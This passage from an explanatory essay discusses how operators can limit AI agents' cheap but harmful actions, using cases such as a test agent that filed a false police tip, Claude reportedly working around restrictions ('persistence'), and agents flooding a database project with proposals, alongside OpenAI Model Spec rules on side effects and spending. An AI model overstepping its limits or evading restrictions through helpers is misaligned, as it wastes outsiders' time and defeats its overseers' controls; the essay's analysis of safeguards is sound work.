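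A spending limit would not have prevented the tip, which cost almost nothing to write. But the tip made work for the police, who had to search their records and answer for what had happened. If it had not ended up as spam, an investigator might have followed a false lead. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions forbade purchases, logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, which spends no money but can waste a detective's time.

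The harm in this case carried no charge, but that does not show that training with free actions caused it. Showing that would take a comparison between models trained with and without a charge for acting. The test also encouraged needless action, because it told the model to think of something to do on a page and then do it. Fortune quotes Anthropic's description of most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That sounds like a habit of taking many actions, but an agent might persist for other reasons, such as instructions that stress finishing the job.

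### Permission rules for cheap actions

An operator can deal with cheap but harmful actions by basing permission on what an action does and whether it is reversible. The prices and rules below are illustrative.

| Action | Price to the operator | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public webpage | About a cent | Allow, up to a set number of requests per site |
| Edit a file that has a saved checkpoint | A few cents | Allow |
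| Send a message or submit a form | About a tenth of a cent | Ask first, unless the recipient is on an approved list |
| Delete data that has no backup | About a tenth of a cent | Always ask |
| Buy something | The price of the item | Ask above a stated amount |

Messages and deletions are the cheapest actions in the table, but they need some of the strictest rules. The software that limits spending can also limit these actions, with an allowance counted in actions instead of dollars. An agent that tests websites could have an allowance of zero form submissions, so that its first attempt to submit a form would be referred to a person.

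A list of forbidden actions lets an agent do anything its writers forgot to include, as the Philadelphia case shows. A list of permitted actions can block too much. If Haiku had been allowed only to read pages and follow links, the software would have blocked the tip, but also harmless forms such as a site's search box. Losing those forms would be an inconvenience in a test, which is less serious than letting a tip reach the police.

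OpenAI's dots are agents that run continuously and work across a person's apps. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users write rules for what a dot may do on its own, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. Keeping the check separate is sensible, since an agent that has misjudged an action may well misjudge whether it needs permission for it.

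Every request for permission also takes someone's time. At two minutes each, twenty requests a day take forty minutes, and a person who approves nearly all of them may stop reading them carefully. An agent can make fewer requests by asking only about actions that are hard to undo.

### Limits that outsiders set

An operator's meter usually leaves out the load on other people's websites because nobody bills for it. Suppose each of the 200 runaway tasks requests 300 pages from the same site over 25 minutes. Each task requests one page every five seconds, which is hardly noticeable, but the site receives 60,000 requests, or 40 a second. The operator can prevent this only by counting requests to each site across all tasks, just as only a shared limit can stop the $4,000 in spending.

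Many operators have little reason to limit their agents, so the people who bear the burden have to set limits themselves. DataFusion, a database project that agents flooded with proposals, has tried both a limit and a charge. The limit allows each outside contributor three open proposals, and it would have stopped the account that opened twelve from going past three.

The total number of open proposals has kept rising because a limit per contributor, like a limit per task, doesn't cap the total. At three each, 167 contributors can keep 500 proposals open, and a contributor can send another as soon as the maintainers close one. A cap on the total would protect the reviewers better, but people who submit the most or the fastest would tend to fill it, and a careful newcomer might have to wait for weeks.

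Charging worked better where it was possible. The long waits for DataFusion's automatic tests ended once contributors had to run them on their own accounts, which gives them some reason to hold back. Projects have no equally simple way to charge contributors for a reviewer's half hour. A project could ask for a small deposit and return it if the proposal was worth reading, but that would also put off students and volunteers with little money.

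### OpenAI's rules on side effects and spending

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and aim to train the models to follow them. An agent often has to decide details that its instructions leave open, and OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says it should do so "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of side effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with them.

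OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version released on 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with the earlier text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A new rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Neither developers nor users can remove this root-level rule. It addresses a real danger in testing, where an agent that mistakes a live website for part of an exercise may send a form that it would never knowingly send to a real office.

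OpenAI has, however, moved the general principle that the model should control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The move matters most when the burden falls on outsiders. The user is the right person to waive a precaution against an agent deleting the user's own files, but a user who tells an agent to send proposals to fifty projects without checking them is waiving a precaution that protects fifty sets of maintainers. The root-level rules still apply, but they deal mainly with much more serious matters, such as physical harm, privacy and breaking the law, and would not usually cover a volunteer's wasted afternoon.

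The 2025 Spec leaves most spending decisions to the people who deploy and use the model. It describes a maximum number of tokens that the model may generate in later messages, which the application sets and the model can't change. A spending limit written into the instructions would count as an ordinary instruction. Because developers rank above users, the model should keep to a developer's $20 limit even when the user tells it to continue. Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged in the new version. He also notes a new statement that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent near its limit shouldn't hand the work to a helper with a new spending limit.

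These statements describe what OpenAI wants its models to do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the models its customers use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only practical use can show how closely they follow it.
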